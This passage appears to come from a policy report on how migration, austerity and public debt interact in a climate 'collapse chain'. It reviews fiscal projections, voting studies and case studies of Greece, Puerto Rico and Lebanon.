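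Lower net migration is already affecting budgets. Britain's net migration fell from 891,000 in 2022 to 171,000 in 2025, according to the OBR's *Forecasting net migration*. The IFS calculates that one cut to the migration forecast, made in spring 2026 because more British people were leaving than statisticians had thought, lowered expected tax revenue in 2030 by about £5 billion.

More immigration would slow the rise in public debt but wouldn't stop it. In 2023 Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) compared net migration of 245,000 a year with 129,000. It projected that debt after 50 years would be lower by 30 percent of GDP with the higher figure, but would still reach about 300 percent. In 2013 the OBR had described higher migration as "delaying some of the fiscal challenges" of aging, because migrants grow old too.

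In the OBR's 2026 scenario for a larger population, debt ends up about 40 percent of GDP higher than in the baseline. The OBR created the extra 9 million people by assuming more births and fewer deaths, which means more schoolchildren and more pensioners. Immigrants mostly arrive at working age, so the scenario does not show how immigration affects public finances.

### How large an inflow would threaten solvency

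A slow inflow of low-paid workers could seriously damage public finances over several decades. In one scenario, the OBR assumed that all new working-age migrants to Britain earn half the average wage for life. By 2073–74 they make up about a fifth of the workforce. The primary balance is worse by 2.9 percent of GDP than if the same number of migrants earned the average wage, and debt is 351 percent of GDP instead of 274. That 77-point difference is more than twice the 33 points that the OBR's 2024 estimate attributed to climate damage. But the comparison doesn't show that Britain would be better off without the low-paid migrants, and debt becomes unsustainable in both cases.

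We can roughly estimate the cost of a sudden inflow of refugees by assuming that each refugee costs the state half of GDP per person in the first year, and that this cost falls steadily to zero over ten years as more of them find work. The German figures suggest that the assumed first-year cost is somewhat too high, but the cost of refugees who never work would not fall to zero. The estimate excludes interest and any economic growth that the refugees bring.

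| Refugees arriving, as a share of the population | Cost in the first year, percent of GDP | Added debt after ten years, percent of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent, once | 0.5 | 3 |
| 5 percent, once | 2.5 | 14 |
| 10 percent, once | 5 | 28 |
| 1 percent, every year | 0.5, rising to 2.75 | 19, and still rising |

A single inflow of 10 percent of the population would therefore add about as much debt as the 2008 financial crisis did in Britain, where debt rose by 29 percent of GDP in two years. Britain avoided a debt crisis, but a country with higher debt and nervous lenders might not. For the EU, 10 percent would be about 45 million people, more than ten times the number of Ukrainians who came in 2022.

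The cost in the last row is the more dangerous one because it is permanent. At 2.75 percent of GDP, it is close to the 3 percent primary surplus that Calcaterra and colleagues treated as the most a government can sustain. The EU would have to receive about 4.5 million refugees every year to reach that cost. Missirian and Schlenker's highest projection is about a million asylum applications a year by 2100, which would eventually cost about 0.6 percent of GDP a year on the same assumptions.

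Israel came close to the 10 percent case in 1990 and 1991, when about 375,000 immigrants arrived, equal to about 8 percent of the population. Most came from the collapsing Soviet Union. Unemployment rose to 11 percent, and the United States guaranteed $10 billion of Israel's borrowing. But the debt ratio was lower at the end of the decade than at the start. Israel is a favorable example because the immigrants were unusually well educated and became citizens at once.

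The threshold could be much lower for a small, heavily indebted euro area state if migrants couldn't move on to neighboring countries. In 2015, about 850,000 people reached Greece by sea, equal to 8 percent of its population, but nearly all continued north within weeks.

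## How voters and governments respond to migration and austerity

Most of the refugees who landed on the Greek islands in 2015 left within 48 hours, but their arrival still changed how the islanders voted that September. Reactions like this start link 7 of the chain, in which migration and austerity move voters and governments toward choices that weaken the state. Economists have measured many such reactions and usually find that they shift the vote by a few percentage points. Governments under this pressure usually restrict arrivals, which interrupts the chain.

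### Arrivals and votes

Refugees who can choose where to live tend to go where people are friendly or housing is cheap, so simply comparing places with many and few refugees can't show whether refugees changed anyone's vote. Researchers instead look for cases in which something other than local opinion determined where refugees went.

Between 1986 and 1998, the Danish government spread refugees across all 275 municipalities roughly in proportion to population, and local councils could choose neither the number nor the timing. Dustmann, Vasiljeva and Damm compared changes in refugee numbers with changes in votes in *Refugee Migration and Electoral Outcomes* (2019). Outside the largest 5 percent of municipalities, an increase of one percentage point in the refugee share of the population added 1.34 points to the anti-immigration vote in parliamentary elections and 2.32 points in municipal ones.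 These gains were large relative to the parties' average vote shares of 7.6 and 5.6 percent. In the largest municipalities, the effect was zero or slightly negative. Some of the gain in municipal elections may have occurred because anti-immigration parties were more likely to run candidates where refugees had arrived.

Distance from Turkey determined which Greek islands received refugees in 2015. Between May and September, more than 200,000 people passed through Lesvos, which has about 80,000 residents. Lemnos, a few miles farther from the Turkish coast, received none. Greece held elections in January and September that year, and *Waking Up the Golden Dawn* (Dinas, Matakos and colleagues, 2019) compares how votes changed on the two kinds of island. Golden Dawn, a neo-fascist party, gained about 2 percentage points more where refugees had landed, an increase of 44 percent on its average share.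 People who were registered to vote on those islands but lived on the mainland barely changed their votes, which suggests that being there during the arrivals affected how people voted.

Brief transit and longer contact with refugees had opposite effects on the far-right vote in Austria. The state of Upper Austria voted in September 2015, while refugees were walking across its border into Germany and municipalities elsewhere in the state were housing asylum seekers. *Contact versus Exposure* (Steinmayr 2021) found that transit raised the far-right vote by about 1.5 points in border municipalities, while hosting lowered it by about 4 points. Local opposition had kept refugees out of some places, so Steinmayr estimated the effect of hosting using whether a municipality already had a large building, such as a student residence or a home for the elderly, because these buildings had nothing to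 do with opinion in 2015.

Contact with refugees explains part of the difference. Many Austrian host towns held welcome events and introduced the refugees in the local paper, while people on the Greek islands and at the Austrian border mostly saw crowds passing through. In Hungary, too, settlements on the refugees' route voted more heavily against refugees in a 2016 referendum, according to *No Country for Asylum Seekers?*. But living near refugees is evidently not enough, because refugees stayed in Denmark's small municipalities and the vote there still moved right. Dustmann and colleagues found that city residents were more likely to have immigrants as friends or colleagues, while rural residents met refugees mainly as neighbors they hadn't chosen.

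Local conditions also affect how voters respond. The Danish reaction was stronger in small municipalities that had more crime and where a larger share of existing immigrants lived on benefits. Competition for public housing may have a similar effect, according to the University of Michigan's *Far-right parties find favor where immigrants, citizens vie for same public housing*.

Local immigration may typically raise the anti-immigration vote by less than the best-known studies suggest. In *Local Immigration and Support for Anti-Immigration Parties*, Cools, Finseraas and Rogeberg combined 20 European studies. A standard average implied that a one-point increase in the immigrant share adds about 0.4 points to the anti-immigration vote. The least precise studies reported the largest effects, a sign that researchers and journals had favored striking results. After they corrected for this, the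 average effect was close to zero, though effects still varied widely between places.

All of these methods compare places within one country, so they miss any change in mood that affects the whole country. The Freedom Party doubled its vote in Upper Austria to more than 30 percent, even though hosting refugees reduced its vote locally. *Did the Refugee Crisis Contribute to the Recent Rise of Far-Right Parties* (Steinmayr 2017) showed that the party's support in the polls had risen along with asylum applications and newspaper coverage. In Germany, arrivals in 2015 and 2016 equaled about 1.4 percent of the population. By a rough calculation using the Danish rate, that would add about 2 points to the anti-immigration vote, but Alternative for Germany gained 8 points between the 2013 and 2017 elections. National politics and the media probably account for much of the rest, but their effects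 are harder to study because they reach the whole country at once, leaving no unaffected places for comparison.

### Cuts, crises and votes

The best-known study of austerity and voting, *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (Fetzer 2019), covers Britain, where the government began cutting welfare in 2010. By 2015, spending per person had fallen by 23 percent after inflation in the average district. The cuts ranged from 6 to 46 percent across districts and were deepest in the poorest. Fetzer found that the UK Independence Party (UKIP), which campaigned to leave the European Union, began to gain in the hardest-hit districts once the cuts took effect. He estimates that austerity added between 3.5 and 11.9 percentage points to UKIP's vote share.

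Fetzer also followed individuals in a survey of 40,000 households. People who lost a benefit, such as social housing tenants whom the government judged to have a spare bedroom, became more likely to support UKIP and to feel that their vote made no difference. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of districts because it tracks the same people before and after a cut.

Fetzer's conclusion about the 2016 referendum is less secure. Leave won by 3.8 points, so a fall of 2 points in its share would have reversed the result. He calculates that without austerity its share would have been at least 6 points lower, assuming that UKIP votes translate into Leave votes as closely as they did across districts. Austerity could well have decided such a close vote, as could several other factors.

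If Fetzer is right, the cuts may have saved the government nothing. They were meant to save about £19 billion a year, or 1 percent of GDP. The OBR assumes that Brexit will eventually make the economy about 4 percent less productive. At British tax levels, that loss costs the treasury about 1.6 percent of GDP a year, or about 1.1 percent after subtracting what Britain used to pay the EU. This is one of the few cases with numbers for the scenario's political loop, in which a government cuts spending to control its debt, voters react, and the result weakens the public finances.

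Later research suggests that austerity also affects voting outside Britain. Ricardo Duque Gabriel, Mathias Klein and Ana Sofia Pessoa (2023) studied more than 200 elections in European regions and found that a 1 percent cut in regional public spending raised the vote for extreme parties by about 3 percentage points. Leonardo Baccini and Thomas Sattler (2025) found that austerity raised the populist vote in regions with many low-skilled, manufacturing or routine jobs, but had little effect elsewhere.

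Financial crises have larger political effects than ordinary recessions. *The political aftermath of financial crises* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) covers more than 800 elections in 20 democracies since 1870. In the five years after a banking crisis, the far-right vote rose by about a third on average, and the number of protests, riots and general strikes more than doubled. The published version, *Going to extremes* (2016), puts the far-right gain at 30 percent, a relative increase that would take a party from 6 percent of the vote to about 8 percent. Ten years after the crisis, most of the effects had faded, though parliaments still contained more parties.

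They did not find the same pattern after ordinary recessions, or even after very deep ones without a banking crisis. This may be because voters forgive a government for an outside shock but not for a failure they blame on bankers and politicians. If so, a flood or drought should do less political harm than the crash of 2008, unless it brings down banks that the government then has to rescue.

The reaction to austerity also fades, and governments can reduce it. In *Austerity Erodes The Governments That Impose It* (Social Europe, 2026), the economists Philipp Heimberger and Anna Matzner report that in 17 wealthy countries between 1980 and 2020, tax rises and spending cuts worth 1 percent of GDP lowered approval of the government by 1.6 points within a year and made a major government crisis 17.5 points more likely. Approval fell by 2.1 points in a downturn but hardly changed in an upswing.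 Packages of spending cuts alone were less popular than those that also raised taxes.

These results make the timing of climate damage important. A government that repairs its budget in good years loses little political support, but one that waits until lenders force it to act will probably have to do so in a slump. The OBR says Britain needs an adjustment of 3.8 percent of GDP, which is much larger than most in the data.

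### When voters blame immigrants for the cuts

Research in Italy and England suggests that austerity makes voters more hostile to immigrants, though collapse scenarios usually treat austerity and migration as separate pressures on voters. *Profiting from Neoliberalism* (Cremaschi 2025) describes a 2010 reform that forced Italian municipalities below a certain population to share services such as policing and waste collection. Services got worse there, and residents became more hostile to immigrants and more likely to vote for radical-right parties such as the League than residents of slightly larger municipalities that were exempt.

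In England, nearly 1,700 local doctors' practices have closed or merged since 2013. Cremaschi and his coauthors found that patients who lost their practice moved toward UKIP and its successor, Reform UK, most strongly in places with more immigration. The parties told voters that immigrants were overloading the health service, though immigrants had not caused most of the closures.

Cremaschi also reports the closest thing to a natural experiment on environmental damage. A plant disease reached the Italian port of Gallipoli by ship and killed millions of olive trees in southern Puglia between 2014 and 2016, then stopped spreading about 200 kilometers to the north. Radical-right parties, above all Brothers of Italy, gained support in the affected area. They gained most in towns that already had poor public services, where people saw the disease as another sign that the state had abandoned them.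 This partly conflicts with the finding that voters forgive outside shocks. Both results can be true if voters' forgiveness depends on how well the state treated their area before the shock.

Cuts to public services could make voters less tolerant of migration they would once have accepted. A government that maintained local clinics and schools might be able to admit more refugees without losing more public support, though nobody has estimated how many more.

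### Closing the border

Governments under pressure over migration usually try to reduce it, and they often succeed:

| Route | Before | After | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey to Greece, by sea | About 850,000 in 2015 | About 30,000 in 2017 | Closed borders in the Balkans; €6 billion from the EU for refugees in Turkey |
| North Africa to Italy, by sea | About 157,000 in 2023 | About 66,000 in 2024 | EU money for Tunisia, whose forces stopped boats |
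| Mexico to the United States, people caught crossing | About 250,000 in December 2023 | Under 10,000 a month from February 2025 | Mexican enforcement; limits on asylum, then its near-closure |

Some of these people took other routes, and arrivals in Spain's Canary Islands reached a record of about 47,000 in 2024. The fall in the United States also began well before President Trump returned to office. The monthly figure had already dropped to about 47,000 by December 2024.

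In the European Union, a new migration pact took effect on June 12, 2026, after ten years of argument. It brings stricter border controls, faster decisions, more digital tracking of applications and more deportations, according to The News International's *EU new migration and asylum pact takes effect today* (2026). People whose compatriots rarely qualify for asylum now go through a quick procedure at the border. Member states must also help those that receive the most arrivals, by taking in asylum seekers, paying or sending other support. For 2026 they agreed to relocate 21,000 people or pay the equivalent, far fewer than the million people who came in 2015. Euronews' *EU migration rules kick in, but enforcement is already in doubt* (2026), published two days before the pact took effect, questioned whether governments would carry out the rules.

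Arrivals increase the anti-immigration vote, which leads governments to close borders, and closed borders reduce arrivals. If the border holds, climate damage abroad can't cause much more migration to wealthy countries (link 5), and those countries avoid the cost of supporting more migrants (link 6). A scenario in which a rich country turns hostile to migrants and is still overwhelmed by them therefore needs an explanation of why the country's border policy failed.

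Border policy could fail because much of it depends on transit states, which can demand more money or stop cooperating. In 2020 Turkey announced that it would no longer stop migrants from leaving for Europe, and thousands gathered at the Greek land border within days. People fleeing a war close to Europe could also arrive faster than guards could turn them back, and governments may not want to turn back neighbors, as when they welcomed Ukrainians.

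Support for anti-immigration parties doesn't necessarily fall when fewer migrants arrive. Germany received less than a third as many first asylum applications in 2024 as in 2016, but Alternative for Germany doubled its share of the vote in the federal election a few months later.

People kept out by closed borders suffer much of the harm. More than 30,000 people have died or disappeared in the Mediterranean since 2014, according to the UN's migration agency. In 2023 UN investigators found that migrants in Libya had suffered crimes against humanity, including slavery and torture, and that European support for the Libyan coast guard had contributed to these crimes. Most people who can't reach a rich country stay in countries with less money to support them.

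Restricting immigration also leaves aging countries with fewer workers. Net immigration to the United States fell from 2.7 million in the year to mid-2024 to 1.3 million in the following year, according to the Census Bureau. The CBO's deficit projections show that losing these workers makes public debt harder to manage. Governments can limit the loss by separating asylum from labor migration. In Italy, Giorgia Meloni campaigned against illegal arrivals, but her government has planned nearly 500,000 work visas for 2026 to 2028.

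### The armed lifeboat and the case for strict borders

The American journalist Christian Parenti calls this kind of response the "armed lifeboat". In *Tropic of Chaos* (2011), he describes rich states that respond to climate change with border guards, surveillance, detention and military operations abroad, while doing little about emissions or poverty. This resembles the older "Fortress World" scenario, but Parenti argues that the strategy would eventually fail because no wall can protect the rest of the world from the consequences if whole regions collapse. He also expects border practices to spread inward and make rich countries more authoritarian.

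Parenti's claim that walls will fail is still untested, since no region has collapsed in the way he imagines. His warning about domestic politics has more support. In June 2025, against the wishes of California's governor, the US government sent about 4,000 National Guard troops and 700 Marines to Los Angeles in response to protests over immigration raids.

Supporters of strict borders argue that control keeps a country generous. The Oxford economist Paul Collier wrote in *Exodus* (2013) that people pay for a welfare state because they feel some regard for those who use it, and that very fast immigration can weaken this feeling. On this view, a government that decides who enters can keep public consent for high taxes and for the refugees it admits.

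The evidence for Collier's argument is mixed. Matz Dahlberg, Karin Edmark and Heléne Lundqvist (2012) found that Swedes became less willing to support generous benefits after the government placed refugees in their municipality. Lena Nekby and Per Pettersson-Lidbom (2017) rechecked the data and disputed the result.

Denmark is the usual example of mainstream parties winning voters back from the radical right by taking a harder line on immigration. Its Social Democrats adopted very strict asylum rules and won the 2019 election, and the anti-immigration Danish People's Party fell from 21 percent of the vote in 2015 to under 3 percent in 2022. But two newer parties with similar views won about 12 percent that year. Across Western Europe, Werner Krause, Denis Cohen and Tarik Abou-Chadi (2023) found no sign that mainstream parties win voters back this way. However, they measured what parties promised,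 and voters may respond differently to a government that reduces arrivals.

### Climate policy and the capacity of the state

Radical-right governments tend to weaken climate policy. Ben Lockwood and Matthew Lockwood (2022) studied wealthy countries between 2007 and 2018 and found that right-wing populists in power had a large negative effect on climate policy. The effect was smaller inside the EU and under proportional voting, because other governments and coalition partners limited what such parties could do. In Sweden, a government that relied on the anti-immigration Sweden Democrats cut the required share of biofuel in gasoline and diesel, and national emissions rose in 2024. Denmark, however, combines strict borders with a law that commits it to cutting emissions by 70 percent between 1990 and 2030.

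One country's policy affects global warming slowly and only slightly. UNEP estimated in 2025 that the American withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement would add about 0.1°C by 2100. That is a serious amount for one government's decision, but it would barely affect the disasters the country faces in the next 20 years. Link 8, in which a weakened state suffers more damage from later disasters, therefore depends much more on whether the government can still protect people than on its climate policy.

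*Populist Leaders and the Economy* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2023) provides the broadest evidence on that question. It covers 51 populist presidents and prime ministers, left and right, since 1900. Fifteen years after such a leader took office, GDP per person was about 10 percent lower than in comparable countries, and courts and other institutions had usually weakened. A loss of that size would raise public debt from 100 percent of GDP to about 111 percent. However, many of these leaders governed in Latin America, so the average may not apply to a rich country with stronger institutions.

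Recent cases are mixed. The US federal government lost roughly a tenth of its civilian workforce in 2025, including staff who forecast storms and organize disaster relief. In Italy under Meloni, by contrast, the budget deficit fell from more than 7 percent of GDP in 2023 to 3.4 percent in 2024, mainly because an expensive housing subsidy was ending.

### Whether a wealthy democracy has broken down this way

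No wealthy democracy has broken down because of climate damage and mass migration. The political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in 1997 that no democracy had ever fallen in a country with a higher income per person than Argentina's in 1975. Every rich country today is far above that level.

Germany in 1933 is the closest historical case involving austerity. It was among the richer countries of its time, and its government had raised taxes and cut spending during a banking crisis and a depression. Gregori Galofré-Vilà and colleagues (2021) found that the Nazi Party did better in the districts where austerity was harsher. But Germany was then far poorer than any wealthy state today, and its democracy was only 14 years old.

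Hungary is a more recent exception to the income rule. Viktor Orbán won a two-thirds majority in 2010, after a financial crisis, an IMF loan and spending cuts. His government rewrote the constitution and took control of much of the media, and by 2018 V-Dem, a Swedish research institute, no longer classified the country as a democracy. Migration didn't bring Orbán to power, though it helped him stay popular, and most of these changes came before refugees crossed Hungary in 2015. The Hungarian state kept collecting taxes, paying pensions and guarding its border, which makes this democratic decline rather than collapse.

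Wealthy democracies can also recover from such a reaction. Golden Dawn became the third-largest party in Greece in 2015 but lost all its seats in 2019, and in 2020 a court ruled that its leaders had run a criminal organization.

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who regularly survey their colleagues, reported that the average rating of American democracy fell from 67 to 55 out of 100 between November 2024 and February 2025. The number of people crossing the Mexican border was also falling during those months, and by February it was already at its lowest in decades.

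## Places where disaster, debt and migration coincided

Since 2010 Greece, Puerto Rico and Lebanon have each had a debt crisis, a disaster and a large movement of people. Climate damage did not cause any of the debt crises, and most of the refugees who reached Greece and Lebanon were fleeing war. But once these governments ran out of money, some of them protected people poorly in the next disaster, which is consistent with link 8 of the chain.

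### Greece, 2010 to 2026

| Year | Debt, percent of GDP | Events | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 128 | The budget deficit reaches 15 percent of GDP, and a new government admits that earlier figures were false | Spending cuts and tax rises begin |
| 2010 | About 148 | Private lenders stop lending | First rescue, €73 billion |
| 2012 | About 162 | Greece can't repay | Private lenders give up about €107 billion; second rescue, €154 billion |
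| 2015 | About 179 | Savers empty their accounts; 850,000 people arrive by sea | Limits on withdrawals; third rescue, €62 billion |
| 2018 | 189 | A fire at Mati, near Athens, kills 104 people | The rescue loans end |
| 2020 | About 209 | Pandemic | Emergency spending, with European help |
| 2023 | About 164 | A record fire in the northeast, then floods in Thessaly | Rebuilding money from Athens and the EU |
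| 2025 | 146 | Steady growth | Large primary surplus |

Greece's debt crisis began without a weather disaster. Its debt was 104 percent of GDP in 2007, and the government kept overspending as a recession began, as Greece's central bank governor recalled in a speech (Stournaras (2026), in *The Greek economy ten years after the crisis*). When lenders refused to keep lending, the government had to cut its deficit very quickly, and the cuts raised the debt ratio.

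Suppose a government with debt of 130 percent of GDP cuts spending by 1 percent of GDP, and this reduces output by 1.5 percent. If taxes are 40 percent of GDP, lower tax revenue cancels 0.6 of the 1 percent it meant to save. Its debt falls slightly, but its economy shrinks by a larger percentage, so the ratio of debt to GDP rises by about 1.6 points. IMF economists later admitted that forecasters had expected budget cuts to reduce output by far less than this.

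Greece lost more than a quarter of its GDP between 2008 and 2016, and unemployment peaked at 27.5 percent. If output had stayed at its 2008 level, debt in 2018 would have been about 140 percent of GDP instead of 189. Output is still more than a tenth below its 2008 level, making this one of the longest economic disasters in any wealthy country since 1945. The population fell from 11.1 million in 2010 to about 10.4 million, partly because more than 400,000 Greeks left to work abroad and partly because deaths exceeded births.

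The refugees who arrived in 2015 had little to do with Greece's debt. When the government limited bank withdrawals at the end of June, fewer than a tenth of that year's arrivals had landed. Savers feared that Greece would leave the euro. After the Balkan borders closed in March 2016, about 60,000 people could not continue north, and the EU provided more than €3 billion over the following years to help Greece shelter them and process their claims. The arrivals did change votes on the islands, but a radical left party opposed to austerity had already won power in January 2015.

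Greece's recent disasters give link 8 some support. Austerity cut the fire service's budget by about a fifth between 2009 and 2017, though the courts that convicted officials over the Mati fire focused on their failure to organize an evacuation. The 2023 fire in the Evros region was the largest recorded in the EU, and most of the 20 or so people it killed were migrants who had recently crossed from Turkey. Weeks later, Storm Daniel flooded the plain of Thessaly, one of the country's main farming regions, and residents of at least one village voted to move. The damage was very roughly 1 percent of GDP, but the debt ratio still fell by more than 10 percentage points that year.

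Greece's public debt continued to fall relative to GDP in 2025, by 8 percentage points. The European Commission's *In-depth review for Greece* (2026) reports a primary surplus of 4.9 percent of GDP that year and GDP growth of 4.9 percent before adjusting for inflation. Its figures imply an average interest rate of about 2.2 percent. According to the debt equation, growth that far above the interest rate lowers the debt ratio by about 4 points and the surplus lowers it by another 5, for a total slightly larger than the actual fall.

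The European Commission now expects Greek public debt to be 135.7 percent of GDP in 2026 and 130.7 percent in 2027, far below what it forecast a year ago (Κομνηνού 2026, *Δημόσιο Χρέος*). The EU's economy commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, therefore expects Greece to no longer be the EU's most indebted state this year (iefimerida.gr 2026, *Ντομπρόβσκις*). Greece also planned to repay €13 billion of its debt early in 2026 (iefimerida.gr 2026, *ΥΠΟΙΚ*). The Commission still rates the medium-term risk to Greek public finances as high.

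### Puerto Rico

Puerto Rico is a US territory. Its residents are American citizens and can move freely to Florida or New York.

| Year | Population | Events | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 3.8 million | A recession starts as a federal tax break for manufacturers ends | The government borrows to cover its deficits |
| 2015–2016 | 3.5 to 3.4 million | The governor calls the debt "not payable", and the territory defaults | Congress creates a board to control the budget |
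| 2017 | 3.3 million | Bankruptcy in May, Hurricane Maria in September | Federal emergency aid |
| 2018 | 3.2 million | The last homes regain power after 11 months | The government closes more than 250 schools |
| 2022 | 3.2 million | Hurricane Fiona cuts power to the whole island | A court approves a large debt reduction |

Before the storm, Puerto Rico's government and its public companies owed more than $70 billion in bonds, about 70 percent of GDP. Because multinational companies' profits inflate the island's GDP, the debt was larger relative to the income that residents received, and about equal to it. The government also owed about $50 billion in pensions that it had not saved for.

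Hurricane Maria did about $90 billion of damage, nearly a year of Puerto Rico's GDP. The island's population fell by about 130,000, or 3.9 percent, in the following year. But half a million people had already left since 2004, most of them to look for work, so the hurricane sped up a migration that was already under way.

When people leave a place, its public debt falls on fewer residents. Puerto Rico's debt of $70 billion is about $18,400 per person with a population of 3.8 million, and about $21,900 with 3.2 million. Collapse scenarios predict that this growing burden will drive still more people out of damaged regions, and Puerto Rico is the clearest real case. The effect there was weaker than the scenarios suggest because so much outside money arrived. The government's main tax revenue was higher two years after the storm than before it, as federal aid and insurance payments paid for rebuilding.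 The population then stayed fairly steady.

The strongest evidence in Puerto Rico is for link 8. Before Maria, the public electricity company was already bankrupt, had lost about a third of its workers in a few years and had neglected its power lines. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that 2,975 people died because of the hurricane, most of them in the following months, when clinics and home medical equipment often had no electricity. A richer utility would also have lost power in 155-mile-per-hour winds but would probably have restored it much sooner. The whole grid failed again on the last day of 2024 and in April 2025, without a hurricane.

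### Lebanon

Lebanon, which is much poorer than a typical wealthy state, took in more refugees for its size than any other country. By 2015 it had well over a million Syrians, and about one resident in four was a refugee.

| Year | Events | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–2015 | More than a million Syrians arrive; debt is about 130 to 140 percent of GDP | Foreign donors pay for much of the aid; Lebanon restricts entry from 2015 |
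| 2019 | Debt reaches about 170 percent of GDP; savers rush to the banks, and mass protests begin | Banks block withdrawals |
| 2020 | The state defaults in March; an explosion at Beirut's port kills more than 200 people in August | The cabinet resigns |
| 2022 | The IMF offers $3 billion in return for reforms | Parliament doesn't pass most of them |
| 2024 | War with Israel; output is nearly 40 percent below its 2019 level | The presidency stays vacant until January 2025 |

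The World Bank estimated in 2013 that the Syrian war would cost Lebanon's budget $2.6 billion over three years, including revenue lost from reduced trade and tourism. That is less than 3 percent of the roughly $90 billion the state owed when it defaulted, though many Lebanese politicians blamed the refugees. Debt had also been higher in 2006, at about 180 percent of GDP, before the refugees came.

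The main cause of Lebanon's collapse was a scheme to keep the Lebanese pound fixed against the dollar. The central bank borrowed dollars from commercial banks at high interest, and the banks attracted those dollars by offering savers high interest. This worked only while new deposits kept coming. When the deposits stopped, the financial system had lost about $70 billion, more than three times the size of the shrunken economy. The pound lost 98 percent of its value, and nearly 40 percent of doctors had left the country or the profession by 2021.

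Climate played a minor part in Lebanon's crisis. In October 2019 about a hundred fires burned across the country while the state's three firefighting helicopters stood unused because nobody had paid for their maintenance. Anger at this fed into the protests that began two days later over a tax on internet calls. Lebanon comes closer to collapse than Greece or Puerto Rico, since its people lost savings, reliable electricity and much of their health care for years. But the army and some ministries continued to work, so "collapse" only partly describes what happened in Lebanon.

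### The links in practice

| Link | Greece | Puerto Rico | Lebanon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Places become uninhabitable | A few villages | For months, in places | No |
| 2. Damage drives out insurers and residents | No | Residents, yes | No |
| 3. Debt and interest push each other up | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Climate damage causes the debt trouble | No | No, it came after default | No |
| 5. Climate damage abroad brings migrants | No, mainly war | No | No, mainly war |
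| 6. Migrants strain the budget | Slightly | Not tested | Somewhat |
| 7. Migration or austerity pushes politics toward weaker government | For some years | Partly | Unclear |
| 8. A weak state protects people less | Possibly | Yes | Yes |

The missing links are those between climate and the other two problems, debt and migration. Three cases are too few to rule out such links, and all three debt crises began when the world was cooler than it is expected to be in 2060. The cases do show that debt can ruin a government on its own, and that people living under a ruined government are in danger when extreme weather hits.

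### What stopped the spiral

European partners and the IMF rescued Greece with €289 billion in loans, according to the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), the euro area's rescue fund. After private lenders took losses in 2012, official lenders held 82 percent of the debt, according to the German foundation FES. They charge low interest, and Greece has until 2060 to repay the last of the ESM's own loans. The ESM estimates that cheap European loans saved Greece 6.7 percent of GDP in 2017 alone. Budget cuts could not have saved that much for long. In the loop formula, the lenders pushed *g* below 1 by holding down the interest rate.

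The same lenders also deepened the slump. Stournaras says that they demanded cuts that were too large and too fast, and that debt relief came late. He was finance minister from 2012 to 2014 and so has a stake in this history, but the IMF has made similar criticisms of its own role.

A central bank can stop a panic faster than a loan program can. In September 2012 the European Central Bank (ECB) offered to buy unlimited bonds of troubled member states under certain conditions, and interest rates fell across southern Europe before it had bought any. Greek banks depended on the ECB for emergency credit, and when it refused to increase that credit in June 2015, they closed for three weeks. Lebanon's central bank could print unlimited pounds, but the country owed dollars, so printing only destroyed the currency.

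Because Puerto Rico is a US territory, the federal government kept paying pensions and medical costs there, insured bank deposits and set aside more than $70 billion for recovery from Hurricane Maria, though much of it arrived years late. There was no bank run. Under a special law, a federal court also reduced the territory's debts by about half. Jamaica got some of the same protection from insurance and credit it had arranged before its hurricane.

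Open borders helped people more than they helped governments. Greeks, Puerto Ricans and Lebanese who left found work and sent money home, and in Lebanon these payments exceeded a third of GDP in 2022. Emigration also lowered unemployment. But most emigrants were young and many were well educated, so the state lost future taxpayers while it still had pensions to pay.

### Who would rescue a large state

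Greece produces about 1.5 percent of the EU's output, so the other members could afford to rescue it. The ESM puts the full cost of the three programs at almost 170 percent of Greek GDP. A rescue on the same scale for the United States would cost more than $50 trillion, over 40 percent of annual world output. The IMF can lend about $1 trillion. If US federal debt matures at the average rate for large wealthy states, close to 30 percent of it, or about $9 trillion, falls due within a year. Even Italy owes about six times the most the ESM can lend.

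The United States would therefore have to rely on its own central bank for a rescue. The Federal Reserve bought more than $1 trillion of government bonds in March and April 2020, when investors were selling them in a panic, and the market calmed. If lenders lost faith in the budget itself, though, purchases on that scale would lead to inflation rather than default. Savers would lose a lot of money, but the country would still have the same farms, factories and power stations.

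A crisis in several large states at once would be harder to manage. In 2008 and 2020 the Federal Reserve lent hundreds of billions of dollars to other central banks, which couldn't print the dollars their countries' banks needed. The United States is also the largest contributor to the IMF. If American politics or finances prevented such help, a country with large dollar debts could end up closer to Lebanon's position than Japan's. Euro area members would depend on the ECB, which has promised since 2022 to buy the bonds of states that follow EU budget rules. France or Italy might not be following those rules when they needed help.

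### Derailment risk

The three cases concern a state's ability to protect its people. Derailment risk extends link 8 to its ability to stop global warming. In *Derailment risk*, Laybourn, Evans and Dyke (2023) present a diagram centered on the "work" that societies put into cutting emissions, adapting to damage and restoring nature, which includes money, materials, labor, time and attention. Climate damage reduces the work available, because people rebuilding a town can't insulate its houses at the same time. Innovation increases it. Political support can rise or fall, since a disaster may lead voters to demand climate action or to demand that the government deal only with the damage.

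Laybourn and colleagues didn't find enough research to tell which political reaction is stronger, so they put a question mark on that arrow in their diagram. The diagram therefore can't show whether derailment is likely. It does make clear that climate work would count as derailed if it grew more slowly than the problem, even if its budget were rising.

One example is a collapse of the Atlantic circulation. The OECD estimates that this, together with 2.5°C of warming, would remove about half of the remaining land suited to wheat and maize. In this scenario, governments would then spend their money and attention on food. The example is a stylized case with no probability given.

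Harris goes further, arguing that disasters will destroy capital and raise borrowing costs until governments can no longer afford clean energy or sea walls, even though the technology exists. He adds that thawing permafrost now emits about 0.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases a year and would emit 5 billion at 3°C of warming, and that somebody would have to pay for centuries to remove these gases.

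The interest rate part of this argument is sound. Wind and solar farms cost a lot to build and little to run, so they are sensitive to borrowing costs. If a company repays the cost of a solar farm over 25 years, raising the interest rate from 3 to 7 percent increases the yearly payment by about half. Higher rates affect a gas plant much less because most of its cost is fuel.

Permafrost is a weaker example. The IPCC's central estimate is that 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warm the world by about 0.45°C, so permafrost emissions of 5 billion tonnes a year would add a little over 0.2°C per century. Removing that carbon dioxide at $200 a tonne would cost $1 trillion a year, less than 1 percent of world output, though nobody has yet reached that price at large scale for permanent storage. The expense would be heavy and last a very long time, but rich countries together could pay it.

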